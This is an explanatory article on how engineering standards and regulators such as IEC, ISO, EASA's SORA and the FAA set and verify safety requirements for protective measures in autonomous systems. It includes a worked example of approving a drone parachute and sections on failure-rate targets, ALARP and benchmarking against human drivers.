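# How engineering standards judge whether a protective measure in an autonomous system is good enough

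## What is being judged: protective measures, the ways they fail, and the standards

Drones, driverless cars, industrial robots and automated aircraft carry equipment to prevent or limit harm, which engineers call protective measures. Examples include parachutes, emergency brakes, geofences that keep a drone inside a permitted area, and systems that steer away from a collision. Before such a machine goes into service, someone has to decide how strong each measure must be and then show that it meets that requirement. Engineering standards, which committees of specialists write for one industry or for many, set out methods for both tasks.

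The first example is a drone with a parachute. How much safer does the parachute make it, and how does anyone know?

### Hazard, risk and demand

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as a drone falling out of control over a street. Risk combines how often harm happens with how severe it is. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its method for assessing drone flights in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The method uses this definition of risk but counts only deaths among people outside the operation, on the ground or in other aircraft. It doesn't count damage to a power station or a loss of privacy, though national authorities may assess these separately.

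A protective measure makes harm less frequent, less severe, or both. Standards also call it a control, mitigation, barrier or safety function. A geofence makes a drone less likely to fall over a crowd, while a parachute makes each fall less deadly but no less frequent. Each time the drone needs its parachute is called a demand, and the chance that the parachute does not act on a demand is its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

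Some invented figures show how these quantities combine. Suppose the drone loses control once in 1,000 flight hours, and one free fall in 50 kills somebody. Without a parachute, that makes 20 deaths per million flight hours. Suppose a parachute is then added with a PFD of 1 in 100, and one descent in 1,000 under an open parachute still kills. The remaining free falls cause 0.2 deaths per million hours and the parachute descents about 1.0, for a total of roughly 1.2. The parachute opens 99 times in 100 but cuts deaths by a factor of only about 17, because most of the remaining deaths happen when it has opened correctly. If the true PFD is 1 in 10, the factor drops to about seven. EASA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so this imaginary drone misses the target even with a PFD of 1 in 100.

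The sum also omits the falls that a parachute causes if it opens when nothing is wrong. EASA counts such an unplanned termination of a flight as a loss of control.

A drone's parachute may go years before it is first needed, while the flight controller that keeps the drone level works continuously. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of the general industrial standard IEC 61508, uses a different metric for each case. It uses the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand for measures that are rarely needed, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour for those in frequent or continuous use.

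### Three kinds of failure

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect a likely collision. It can fail to protect a pedestrian in three different ways, and evidence that rules out one may be irrelevant to the others.

A solder joint in the car's forward radar might crack after six years of vibration, cutting off the signal. This is a random hardware failure, meaning one caused by wear or chance physical faults. Engineers can't predict when a particular joint will crack, but they can estimate a failure rate across many thousands of radars. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car standard ISO 26262, treats that rate as constant and denotes it λ. The evidence is then largely a calculation. If a radar fails on average once in ten million hours, its chance of failing during 5,000 hours of driving is about 5,000 divided by 10,000,000, or one in 2,000.

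In *NHTSA Recall 20V-144* (2020), a letter to owners of certain 2019 and 2020 models, Volvo Car USA said that incompatible software and hardware might stop the emergency braking system from detecting obstacles and braking for them. NHTSA (2020), the American road-safety regulator, put the number of cars potentially affected at 121,605. The ordinary brakes worked normally, no part had worn out, and the remedy was a software update. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one that comes from a mistake in specification, design or code and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Replacing a component with a new one of the same design would leave the mistake in place.

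The entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, includes an ISO definition that gives systematic failures a probability of 1 once their conditions are present. Chance affects only whether those conditions occur, and nobody knows what they are for a mistake that hasn't been found. Evidence about systematic failure therefore comes mostly from how engineers wrote the requirements, reviewed the design and tested the code. IEC acknowledges that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows manufacturers to treat the numerical target for a safety function as achieved once they have met every requirement in the standard. Those requirements draw on industrial experience and judgement, so the resulting figure is an agreed convention rather than a measurement.

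The remaining kind of failure can occur without a broken part or a coding error. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, that varied the street lighting and the pedestrian's clothing. The tests used a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from model year 2023. Automotive Dive reported that reflective strips, which help human drivers see a person in the dark, made some of the cars' braking systems perform worse. In separate tests by AAA, an American motoring association, the systems avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60 percent of them in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's summary, *AAA*. High-visibility clothing had no consistent effect in the AAA tests, with results ranging from better avoidance to a complete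 loss of detection.

This is a performance limitation, meaning that the measure works as its engineers built it but cannot cope with the situation. Neither failure rates nor code reviews would reliably reveal it. Engineers have to look for situations that cause trouble and test the system in them, and they also have to deal with situations nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this sort and lists emergency intervention systems among its main subjects. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the car industry standards association ASAM, describes the proof in two parts: the function behaves safely in the known scenarios, and the likelihood of meeting scenarios that are unknown and unsafe is low enough.

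These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. The IEC defines random hardware failures as resulting from degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, called this definition incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that alter a bit in a computer's memory. Such an event happens at random but doesn't necessarily degrade the hardware. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by including transient faults among the faults it considers.

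Mistakes in the specification are harder to classify. If nobody told the developers that pedestrians wear reflective strips, one engineer may call the result a systematic failure and another a performance limitation. In the 2011 edition of its vocabulary, ISO noted that an incorrect specification is a source of failure. In 2018 it removed that note and tied the word "failure" to a fault in the system. It later placed insufficient specifications within the scope of ISO 21448. A carmaker can therefore control every fault under ISO 26262 and still sell a car that does not detect a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

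### How strong, and how well shown

The parachute's PFD of 1 in 100 describes its integrity, which is how much risk reduction a protective measure delivers. Engineers use the term assurance for how well someone has shown that the measure achieves the integrity claimed for it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Two identical parachutes can differ greatly in assurance if one manufacturer has records of drop tests and the other has only a sales brochure.

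European drone rules grade integrity and assurance separately, each as low, medium or high, then combine them into a single grade called robustness. The table, which follows EASA, shows the robustness for each combination.

| Integrity of the measure | If assurance is low | If assurance is medium | If assurance is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Low |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium |
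| **High** | Low | Medium | High |

Every cell follows from one rule: robustness equals the lower of the two grades. (In machine learning the same word usually means something else, namely that a model's output stays stable when its input changes slightly.)

The grade of assurance depends on who has looked at the evidence. At the low grade, the applicant declares that the measure achieves the required integrity, and the authority may ask to see the evidence later. At the medium grade, the declaration refers to supporting evidence, which the applicant normally hands over. At the high grade, the authority or a body it designates verifies that the measure achieves the required integrity. EASA's annexes give more specific criteria for particular measures, and these take precedence over the general descriptions above.

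Suppose an operator has a parachute of medium integrity but offers only a declaration as evidence, which gives low assurance. The operator then receives credit only for a low-robustness measure. Buying a better parachute would not change this, because high integrity with low assurance also gives low robustness. Spending the money on a test programme would help more, though a parachute with low integrity would still have low robustness however much it was tested.

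The rule is blunt, since a parachute backed only by a declaration may work superbly. The table sets how much credit an authority should give the parachute before knowing how well it works, and does not estimate the chance that it works well. This caution puts makers of good equipment with little documentation at a disadvantage, which is probably right when the people under the flight path have no say.

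Other standards separate integrity and assurance less cleanly. Under IEC 61508, a single safety integrity level (SIL) specifies both a band of failure probability and a set of required methods. Readers who see "integrity" in an industrial data sheet therefore have to check whether it refers to the device's performance, the care its developers took, or both.

### Who writes the rules and who checks

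The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish standards that their expert committees draft and their national members vote on. Neither body approves products. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. Independent certification bodies issue certificates of conformity, and IEC accepts no responsibility for their services. A standard becomes binding when a law or regulator adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract.

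Regulators often set a requirement and then publish a means of compliance, which is a method they accept, but do not require, for showing that an applicant meets it. For example, Regulation 2019/947 requires a risk assessment for drone flights in its "specific" category, which lies between everyday low-risk flying and operations that need full aircraft certification. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities from many countries, wrote a procedure called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), and EASA publishes version 2.5 of it as an acceptable means of compliance.

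Riskier operations require more outside checking. SORA assigns each operation a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. For SAIL I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. At SAIL IV, EASA expects a design verification report issued by EASA, and at SAIL V and VI it expects a type certificate, the approval that ordinary aircraft designs receive. At any SAIL, an operator who claims high robustness for a measure that softens the impact with the ground, such as a parachute, should have an EASA report for that measure. The national authority remains responsible for the operation, including the crew and procedures.

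Carmakers in the United States, by contrast, certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no agency approves a design before sale. Much of the outside scrutiny comes afterwards, through defect reports and recalls like Volvo's.

### The main standards

IEC 61508 is the basis for many other standards, including ones for process plants, nuclear power stations, machinery and cars. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives 2010 as the date of the current second edition and early 2027 for the third. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Aviation developed its standards separately. SAE International publishes ARP4754B, a guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, and the American body RTCA publishes DO-178C for airborne software. UL 4600, from the American safety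 organisation UL, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars and centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Standard | Sector | What it grades | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industry in general | Safety functions of electrical, electronic and programmable systems | SIL 1 to 4; 4 is strictest |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Safety requirements against malfunctions | Automotive SIL (ASIL) A to D; D is strictest |
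| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Risk from insufficient specification or performance | No levels; an argument that the remaining risk is reasonable |
| ARP4754B | Civil aircraft | Rigour in developing functions and items | Development assurance level (DAL) A to E; A is strictest |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Rigour in developing and verifying software | Software level A to E; A is strictest |
| SORA, in the EASA version | Drones, "specific" category | The operation, and each measure within it | SAIL I to VI; robustness low to high |
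| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | The safety case | No levels; an assessment of the argument and its evidence |

Level A is the strictest level for aircraft but the least strict of the four ASILs for cars. Suppliers also cannot convert one grade into another by matching the scales, because a SIL applies to a safety function, a DAL to the development of a function or item, and a SAIL to a whole drone operation, including its crew and location.

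## A complete small case: approving a parachute for a drone

Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a fixed-wing drone that measures 4 m across, weighs 20 kg and flies at up to 50 m/s. The route passes scattered houses in an area with at most 400 people per square kilometre. The company plans to fit a parachute and claim credit for it under version 2.5 of SORA, which has applied in Europe since EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). The case is invented, but it uses EASA's tables and limits.

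### From the flight to its SAIL

SORA has ten steps. In step 1 the company describes the flight. In steps 2 and 3 it assesses the risk to people on the ground, before and after protective measures, and in steps 4 to 6 the risk of collision with crewed aircraft. Step 7 combines the two risks into the SAIL. Step 8 covers containment, which keeps a stray drone out of neighbouring areas. In step 9 the SAIL determines how robustly the company must meet each of 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance and the radio link. In step 10 the company assembles its evidence.

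The ground risk class runs from 1 to 10 and depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. EASA's table has five columns for drone size, and a 4 m drone falls in the column for drones up to 8 m. In that column, a density below 50 people per square kilometre gives class 5, below 500 gives class 6, and below 5,000 gives class 7. The densest stretch of the route sets the class for the whole flight, so the company starts in class 6.

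The air risk class runs from a, where a drone will hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to d, where the risk of collision is highest. The example assumes class b.

EASA uses the label M2 for parachutes and other measures that soften the impact with the ground after a loss of control. A medium-robustness M2 measure lowers the ground risk class by one if it cuts the risk to people by about 90 percent. A high-robustness measure lowers the class by two if it cuts the risk by about 99 percent, and a low-robustness measure does not lower it. One class corresponds roughly to a factor of ten in risk, because the population bands in the table mostly rise by factors of ten.

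| Parachute | Ground risk class | SAIL in air risk class b | SAIL in class c | SAIL in class d | Design approval needed in class b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | V | VI | Type certificate |
| Medium robustness | 5 | IV | IV | VI | EASA design verification report |
| High robustness | 4 | III | IV | VI | Designer's statement, plus an EASA report on the parachute |

The same parachute can therefore lower the SAIL a great deal or not at all, depending on the air risk class. In class c, the better parachute lowers it no more than the medium one does, and in class d neither lowers it, because a parachute does not prevent a mid-air collision.

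A parachute can also raise the ground risk. The drone drifts under the open canopy, so the company has to recalculate the ground buffer around its flight area, and a wider buffer may include a village with a higher population density.

### Three routes to the credit

SORA assumes that an uncontrolled drone kills most of the people it hits. How many it hits depends on its critical area, the area of ground on which a falling drone would strike a standing person. A parachute can shrink this area, make each hit less deadly, or do both. EASA's *Means of compliance with SORA M2 (medium robustness)* (2023) provides for all three, and one inequality covers them:

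lethality × (critical area with the parachute ÷ nominal critical area) ≤ 0.1

Lethality here is the chance that a hit kills. An applicant who relies on only one of the two factors, lethality or the area ratio, sets the other to 1. For high robustness, the limit becomes 0.01 in EASA's draft *Means of compliance with SORA M2 (high robustness)* (2024).

The nominal critical area comes from a table, and the values differ between EASA documents. For a 4 m drone, it is 800 m² in the 2023 document but 650 m² in the 2024 draft and in SORA 2.5. For a 3 m drone, EASA's slides for industry, *MoC on M2 medium robustness* (2023), used 135 m². The figure was 80 m² five months later and is now 65 m². In SORA 2.5, EASA tells designers to use the newer values as their baseline but also accepts the 2023 document as a means of compliance, and it still listed that document as "not superseded" in August 2026.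 The calculations below use 650 m² except where they compare it with 800 m².

To claim the credit through area alone, the company needs a critical area of at most 65 m² for medium robustness. EASA works an example for large drones that descend at no more than 8 m/s in winds of up to 14 m/s. A drone takes about a quarter of a second to fall the last 1.8 m, the height of a person, and the wind carries it some 3 m sideways in that time. EASA uses 3.5 m, and adds 0.3 m to the drone's size for the width of a person. With the company's 4 m drone in place of EASA's 8 m one, the sum is:

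3.5 × 4.3 + π × (4.3 ÷ 2)² = 15.1 + 14.5 = 29.6 m²

That easily meets the medium limit. High robustness would require 6.5 m² or less, but the drone's own footprint, the 14.5 m² in the sum, is more than twice that, so with this geometry no parachute could earn the 4 m drone two classes by reducing the area alone.

The margin at medium robustness is comfortable partly because the table uses 650 m² for every drone between 3 and 8 m, which gives a 4 m drone a generous baseline. EASA limits one form of double counting. If a company has already used a smaller calculated area to move its drone into a lower column in step 2, it must measure the parachute's effect against that column's value.

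Relying on reduced lethality alone suits light drones. EASA accepts an impact energy below 175 joules as evidence that at most one in ten people hit would die. The company's drone descends at 6 m/s, and an 8 m/s wind brings its combined speed to 10 m/s. The drone weighs 20 kg, so its impact energy is ½ × 20 × 10² = 1,000 joules, almost six times the limit. To meet the limit at that speed, it would have to weigh less than 3.5 kg. The company could instead use crash-test methods to show that the worst kind of hit has at most a 30 percent chance of causing serious injury, which EASA equates with a 10 percent chance of death. For high robustness, the draft energy limit is 80 joules, which corresponds to a weight of 1.6 kg at the same speed.

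Combining the two effects might still get the drone to high robustness. Its area ratio is 29.6 ÷ 650, or 0.046, so lethality could be as high as 22 percent before the product of the two exceeded 0.01. It is doubtful that a 20 kg drone can meet that figure. EASA cites tests in which an 11 kg drone hit a dummy's head at 10 m/s, with an estimated 25 percent chance of death. It puts the average for such drones below 10 percent, since most hits are glancing, but for drones of 11 to 25 kg it assumes only that lethality is below 50 percent. At 50 percent, the product is 0.023, which is better than medium robustness requires but not good enough for high.

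The choice of table can decide a closer case. Suppose the wind drags the open parachute along the ground, increasing the critical area to 200 m², and lethality is 0.4. The product is exactly 0.1 with a nominal area of 800 m², so the parachute passes, but with 650 m² it is 0.123 and the parachute misses the target.

### What the manufacturer has to prove

A calculated area counts for credit only after someone shows that the parachute behaves as the calculation assumes. For medium robustness, EASA wants evidence about the parachute's effect, its reliability and any danger it adds.

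To establish the parachute's effect, the worked example for large drones requires at least two representative flight tests, which measure the descent speed and the height the drone loses before it settles into a steady descent. The results set limits on the operation, including a minimum flying height below which the drone cannot rely on its parachute. This minimum is the greatest loss of height in any test plus twice the length of the parachute assembly. If a pilot has to trigger the parachute by hand, the manufacturer adds the distance the drone would fall freely in three seconds, which is about 44 m ignoring air resistance.

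Approval is easier for small drones. For drones of up to 3 m and 25 kg, EASA accepts parachutes that pass the tests in ASTM F3322-18, an industry standard. EASA also limits the combined speed of descent and wind to 10 m/s, because the standard had no such limit. The company's drone is too large to qualify.

Reliability after activation must be at least 90 percent. The manufacturer must carry out at least 30 representative activations, all successful, with at least one in a representative flight. The others may be done on the ground if they exercise the whole chain from trigger to open canopy.

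These tests would be worth little if the fault that brings the drone down also disabled the parachute. For example, if one battery powers both the flight controls and the parachute's trigger, a dead battery causes the crash and stops the parachute from opening. EASA therefore asks the manufacturer to list every probable malfunction that could cause a crash and to explain how the parachute would still open in each case. No single failure should both cause the loss of control and make the parachute less effective.

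The parachute must also not add danger, and the main concern is that it opens when nothing is wrong. EASA gives the example of a drone that is allowed to lose control once in 1,000 hours, with a parachute that opens by mistake every 100 hours. The parachute then causes ten crashes for every one that the drone's design allows. At SAIL I, EASA asks for no evidence on this point, and at SAIL II it requires only that no unwanted opening occurs during the tests. From SAIL III upwards, the manufacturer has to analyse unwanted openings as part of the whole system's safety assessment. This threshold is sensible because 30 activations provide almost no information about an event that should happen less than once in 1,000 hours.

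### Why about 30 activations are enough

EASA does not explain the number 30, but a short calculation gives 29. If a parachute works with probability R each time, it works n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. A parachute that is no better than 90 percent reliable would therefore pass all 29 trials with a probability of at most 0.9²⁹, or 0.047, which is less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this showing 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. With 28 trials the probability is 0.052, slightly above the 0.05 limit for 95 percent confidence.

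The general formula, for a number of trials fixed in advance and no failures, is n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), where C is the confidence.

| Reliability to show | Successes needed in a row for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |

EASA's text gives only the reliability and the number of tests. The 95 percent confidence comes from this calculation. It means that a parachute at or below the reliability limit would pass the tests at most about 5 percent of the time, not that a parachute that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

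A parachute that works 95 percent of the time has only a 21 percent chance of getting through the test's 30 activations without a failure, and even one that works 99 percent of the time fails the test about one time in four. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to aim well above 90 percent.

A parachute with 90 percent reliability passes all 30 trials about once in 24 attempts, so a manufacturer could eventually get a pass just by repeating the series. After a failure, EASA forbids a repeat until the manufacturer has analysed the cause and made any necessary design changes. In its parachute examples, a new series of 30 then begins.

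One weakness in this evidence is that 29 of the 30 activations may happen on the ground. The formula gives every trial equal weight, but a parachute on a test stand does not have to open beside a tumbling wing. For faults that appear only in flight, the evidence may be a single success, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that reliability is at least 5 percent. EASA leaves it to designers to fly more tests where their design needs them.

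### How much risk the parachute removes

A parachute that meets both 90 percent figures works in 90 percent of emergencies and then removes 90 percent of the risk, so overall it removes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. This leaves 19 percent of the original risk. The ground risk therefore falls by a factor of about five, but the company gets credit for a factor of ten.

EASA's wording allows this. The earlier SORA 2.0 required a medium parachute to make the effects of an impact "significantly" smaller but gave no figure. In 2023, EASA set the target at 90 percent and said that reaching it approximately was acceptable. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the agency then adjusted the M2 criterion in SORA 2.5 to reflect the 2023 document. The criterion is now a reduction of "approximate 1 order of magnitude".

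EASA sets no tolerance for "approximately", so it is unclear how large a deviation is allowed. In its example of an 8 m drone, the critical area is 83.2 m², which is 4 percent over the limit of 80 m², and EASA calls this "acceptably similar". With the same parachute, the area would be 28 percent over the 65 m² in SORA 2.5. Both excesses are much smaller than the near-doubling that results from multiplying the two minimum figures.

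A parachute that passes 30 activations is probably more than 90 percent reliable, and at 99 percent reliability the total reduction would be 89 percent. EASA also describes SORA's assumptions as credible and conservative, so there may be some slack elsewhere in the calculation. But the means of compliance does not reserve any of that slack for parachutes that fail to open. A company that wants to claim a true 90 percent reduction should multiply the two figures itself and aim for a parachute that exceeds both minimums.

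### A parachute in place of a reliable aircraft

For the company's drone, a high-robustness parachute would lower the SAIL from V to III. Each step down permits ten times as many losses of control, so the drone could crash 100 times as often as without a parachute. SORA's credit therefore lets a parachute make up for a good deal of unreliability, although EASA warns in the draft for high robustness that M2 measures are not "an alternative to having a safe and reliable UAS design" (the UAS is the drone and its ground equipment).

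The case for the exchange is that people on the ground care much more about whether a drone kills them than whether it crashes. A parachute is also simpler than a flight control system, and a manufacturer can test it 30 times in a few weeks. A similar test could not show that a drone loses control less than once in 100,000 hours.

The argument against the credit is that the parachute may remove less risk than the credit assumes. The draft requires 99 percent reliability after activation and a 99 percent reduction in risk, which together leave about 2 percent of the original risk. With 100 times as many crashes, the risk on the ground could be twice what SORA would have allowed without the parachute. The draft also permits 95 percent reliability if a check before each flight can confirm that the whole parachute system works. If the check did not raise the true reliability above 95 percent,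 about 6 percent of the risk would remain, and the total could be six times what SORA would have allowed. For a medium parachute at its minimum figures, with a credit of one SAIL step, the total could be 1.9 times as high.

EASA's draft has a partial answer. If the parachute malfunctions and becomes useless, for instance by opening while the engine is running and tangling in the propeller, the manufacturer must treat the event as if the drone had no parachute. Such malfunctions must therefore be as rare as SAIL V requires, although most of the drone has to meet only SAIL III. The draft also requires the parachute to open without any action by the pilot. These conditions make the exchange safer but remove much of the company's savings.

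The draft's figures are not yet final requirements. In November 2025, EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to SpecialCondition Light UAS*, a status table for applicants, listed the medium-robustness method as "Adopted" and the high-robustness one as "Ongoing". Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, described the table as a living document, so its entries may have changed. SORA 2.5 already requires automatic activation for high robustness, but its M2 criteria set no percentage for how reliably the parachute must open. Until EASA adopts a final method, applicants must agree on one with the agency.

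The company would probably do better to claim medium robustness, which its 4 m drone can reach through critical area alone. That puts the flight at SAIL IV. Once EASA has issued its design verification report, the national authority can decide whether the drone may fly.

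## Setting the target: from the severity of harm to a tolerable failure rate

SORA required the power-line company's parachute to remove about 90 or 99 percent of the risk. Airliner designers cannot look up such a figure for every function. They derive each target from the harm a failure would cause, and require more harmful failures to be rarer.

### Functional hazard assessment

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers name a function, list the ways it can fail, and judge the worst credible effect of each. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, recommends in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that manufacturers of large aircraft do this early. At that stage they can work from the functions alone, because the result will influence how many sensors or computers the system needs.

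One piece of equipment can have several entries in the assessment, which the FAA calls failure conditions, and each gets its own severity class. One example is the thrust reverser, which directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it stays shut on a long, dry runway, the wheel brakes can stop the aircraft, but on a short, icy runway the same failure might send the aircraft off the end. If the reverser opens in flight, the pilots may lose control. If it moves while a mechanic is standing next to it, it can injure or kill the mechanic.

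| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too busy to be relied on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
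| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Assessors assign the severity class by judgment, not by formula. They have to count whatever could make the effect worse, such as bad weather, if they expect it to coincide with the failure. They may also count whatever softens the effect, such as a second system that does the same job or a crew that notices the failure and deals with it. Only the failure conditions they identify get a target. They have to look for combinations as well as single failures, since two failures that are each minor can be catastrophic together.

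The permitted rate for catastrophic failures is 100 times lower than for hazardous ones, and the classification can depend on whether a failure kills one person or two. The FAA once proposed a note defining a "small number" of deaths as one. Manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive, and the FAA dropped the note from the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). It accepted that what applicants consider a small number varies with the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

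The rates are usually averages over a typical flight. But if a failure matters only during landing, a manufacturer could make it look ten times rarer by averaging the risk over a ten-hour flight, so the FAA applies the limit to each flight in such cases. The FAA also treats the limits as orders of magnitude, because data on component failures are imprecise. It can therefore still accept a calculated rate of three in a billion for a catastrophic failure.

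### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them. It reasoned that the systems of a new design should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft together. The authority instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

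10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody had counted the 100 conditions. *System Design and Analysis*, from a European group of regulators called the Joint Aviation Authorities, uses the same derivation and says that the number was assumed "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic failure once in a million hours on average, which was the rate of severe accidents from all causes when the British authority made its calculation.

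A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. Any one condition at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would still have about nine catastrophes.

The FAA says that it has kept these values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and that they are not goals for the accident rate. It also won't accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The safety record is good. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gave a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in 2.5 to 3 million flights. But that record reflects everything the industry does for safety, so it cannot show that one in a billion was the right number.

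### No single failure may be catastrophic

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Suppose an aircraft would crash if a certain bolt broke, and the manufacturer calculates that the bolt breaks once in ten billion hours. That rate is ten times lower than the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but the design is still unacceptable. The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the failures of two computers that share a power supply may count as one failure.

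The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, but it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. The JAA wrote that service experience without the failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

The FAA is more lenient with some protective measures, such as a cargo-hold fire-suppression system, which is needed only when there is a fire. If such a system has no backup, the FAA may accept that a single failure disables it, provided the failure meets the standard for a major failure condition.

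### Matching the risk of crewed aviation

SORA sets its limits so that drones would endanger people not involved in the flight no more than crewed aircraft do, a level of risk that EASA says people regard as socially acceptable. On the ground, the limit is one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by looking out, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

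The two collision rates differ by a factor of 100, which makes sense given how many people are on board. If every collision kills everyone in the crewed aircraft, a light aircraft with two people at the first rate and an airliner with 200 at the second both give two deaths per ten million hours. These limits cover all causes together, while the airliner's limit of one in a billion applies to a single failure condition. SORA's limit of one in a million on the ground is therefore not a thousand times laxer than the airliner's.

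A limit per flight hour does not cap the total number of deaths. If drones flew 100 million hours a year at exactly SORA's limit, they would kill 100 people on the ground each year. People on the ground may have accepted the risk from airliners, which they use themselves, without agreeing to the same risk from parcel deliveries. However, a cap on total deaths would make one operator's approval depend on how much everyone else flies. Regulators can also tighten an hourly limit as traffic grows, though SORA has no automatic mechanism for this.

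For the most demanding drone operations, EASA also sets rates for individual failure conditions. The table compares the rates per flight hour in EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025) with those for large aircraft.

| | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Drone at SAIL VI | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
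| Drone at SAIL V | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The drone limits are looser, but the catastrophic class is wider, starting at one expected death. At these SAILs, the designer must assume that a crash kills somebody unless there is a reason it would not, such as a landing area closed to the public. The ban on catastrophic single failures also applies. The limits also cover a device that ends the flight in an emergency, because EASA treats its accidental activation as catastrophic.

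If ten catastrophic conditions each occurred at the SAIL V limit and killed one person each time, they would cause one death per million hours, which is SORA's entire allowance for deaths on the ground.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a test from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers describe a risk reduced to this level as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

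Suppose a company expects better emergency brakes to prevent 0.1 deaths over the life of its delivery robot fleet. If it values each death avoided at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. If the brakes cost £150,000, the company clearly has to fit them. If they cost £400,000, it probably still has to, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If they cost £4 million, 20 times the benefit, it could reasonably refuse.

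The calculation assumes that the company can put a price on preventing a death and knows how much risk the brakes remove. It also gives the designer no figure to aim for at the start, and two competent assessors may disagree about where gross disproportion begins. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, narrows this disagreement by setting upper and lower limits. It regards a risk of death above about one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public in almost all circumstances, and it seldom asks for further risk reduction below about one in a million a year.

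A fixed target has the opposite weakness. It gives a manufacturer that has reached one in 100,000 no reason to add a £10 part that would make the system ten times safer, while the ALARP test would require the part. The two approaches work well together. The fixed target sets the maximum failure rate, and the ALARP test requires manufacturers to go further where that is cheap.

### The competent and careful human driver

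Regulators have used a human driver as the benchmark for driverless cars. In January 2026, a United Nations working party adopted a draft global regulation on automated driving, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, the car must not pose an unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

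This assumes that the public accepts the risk of sharing the road with a careful driver. Accident statistics don't show how large that risk is, because they also include drunk and tired drivers. Engineers can instead describe a model driver and calculate how that driver would perform in a given situation.

Suppose the model driver is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers 20 m before braking starts and another 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or 29 m, before it stops. This driver would stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 55 m ahead, so the automated car must too. If the pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead, the model driver hits her at about 11 m/s, and the automated car must not hit her any faster than that.

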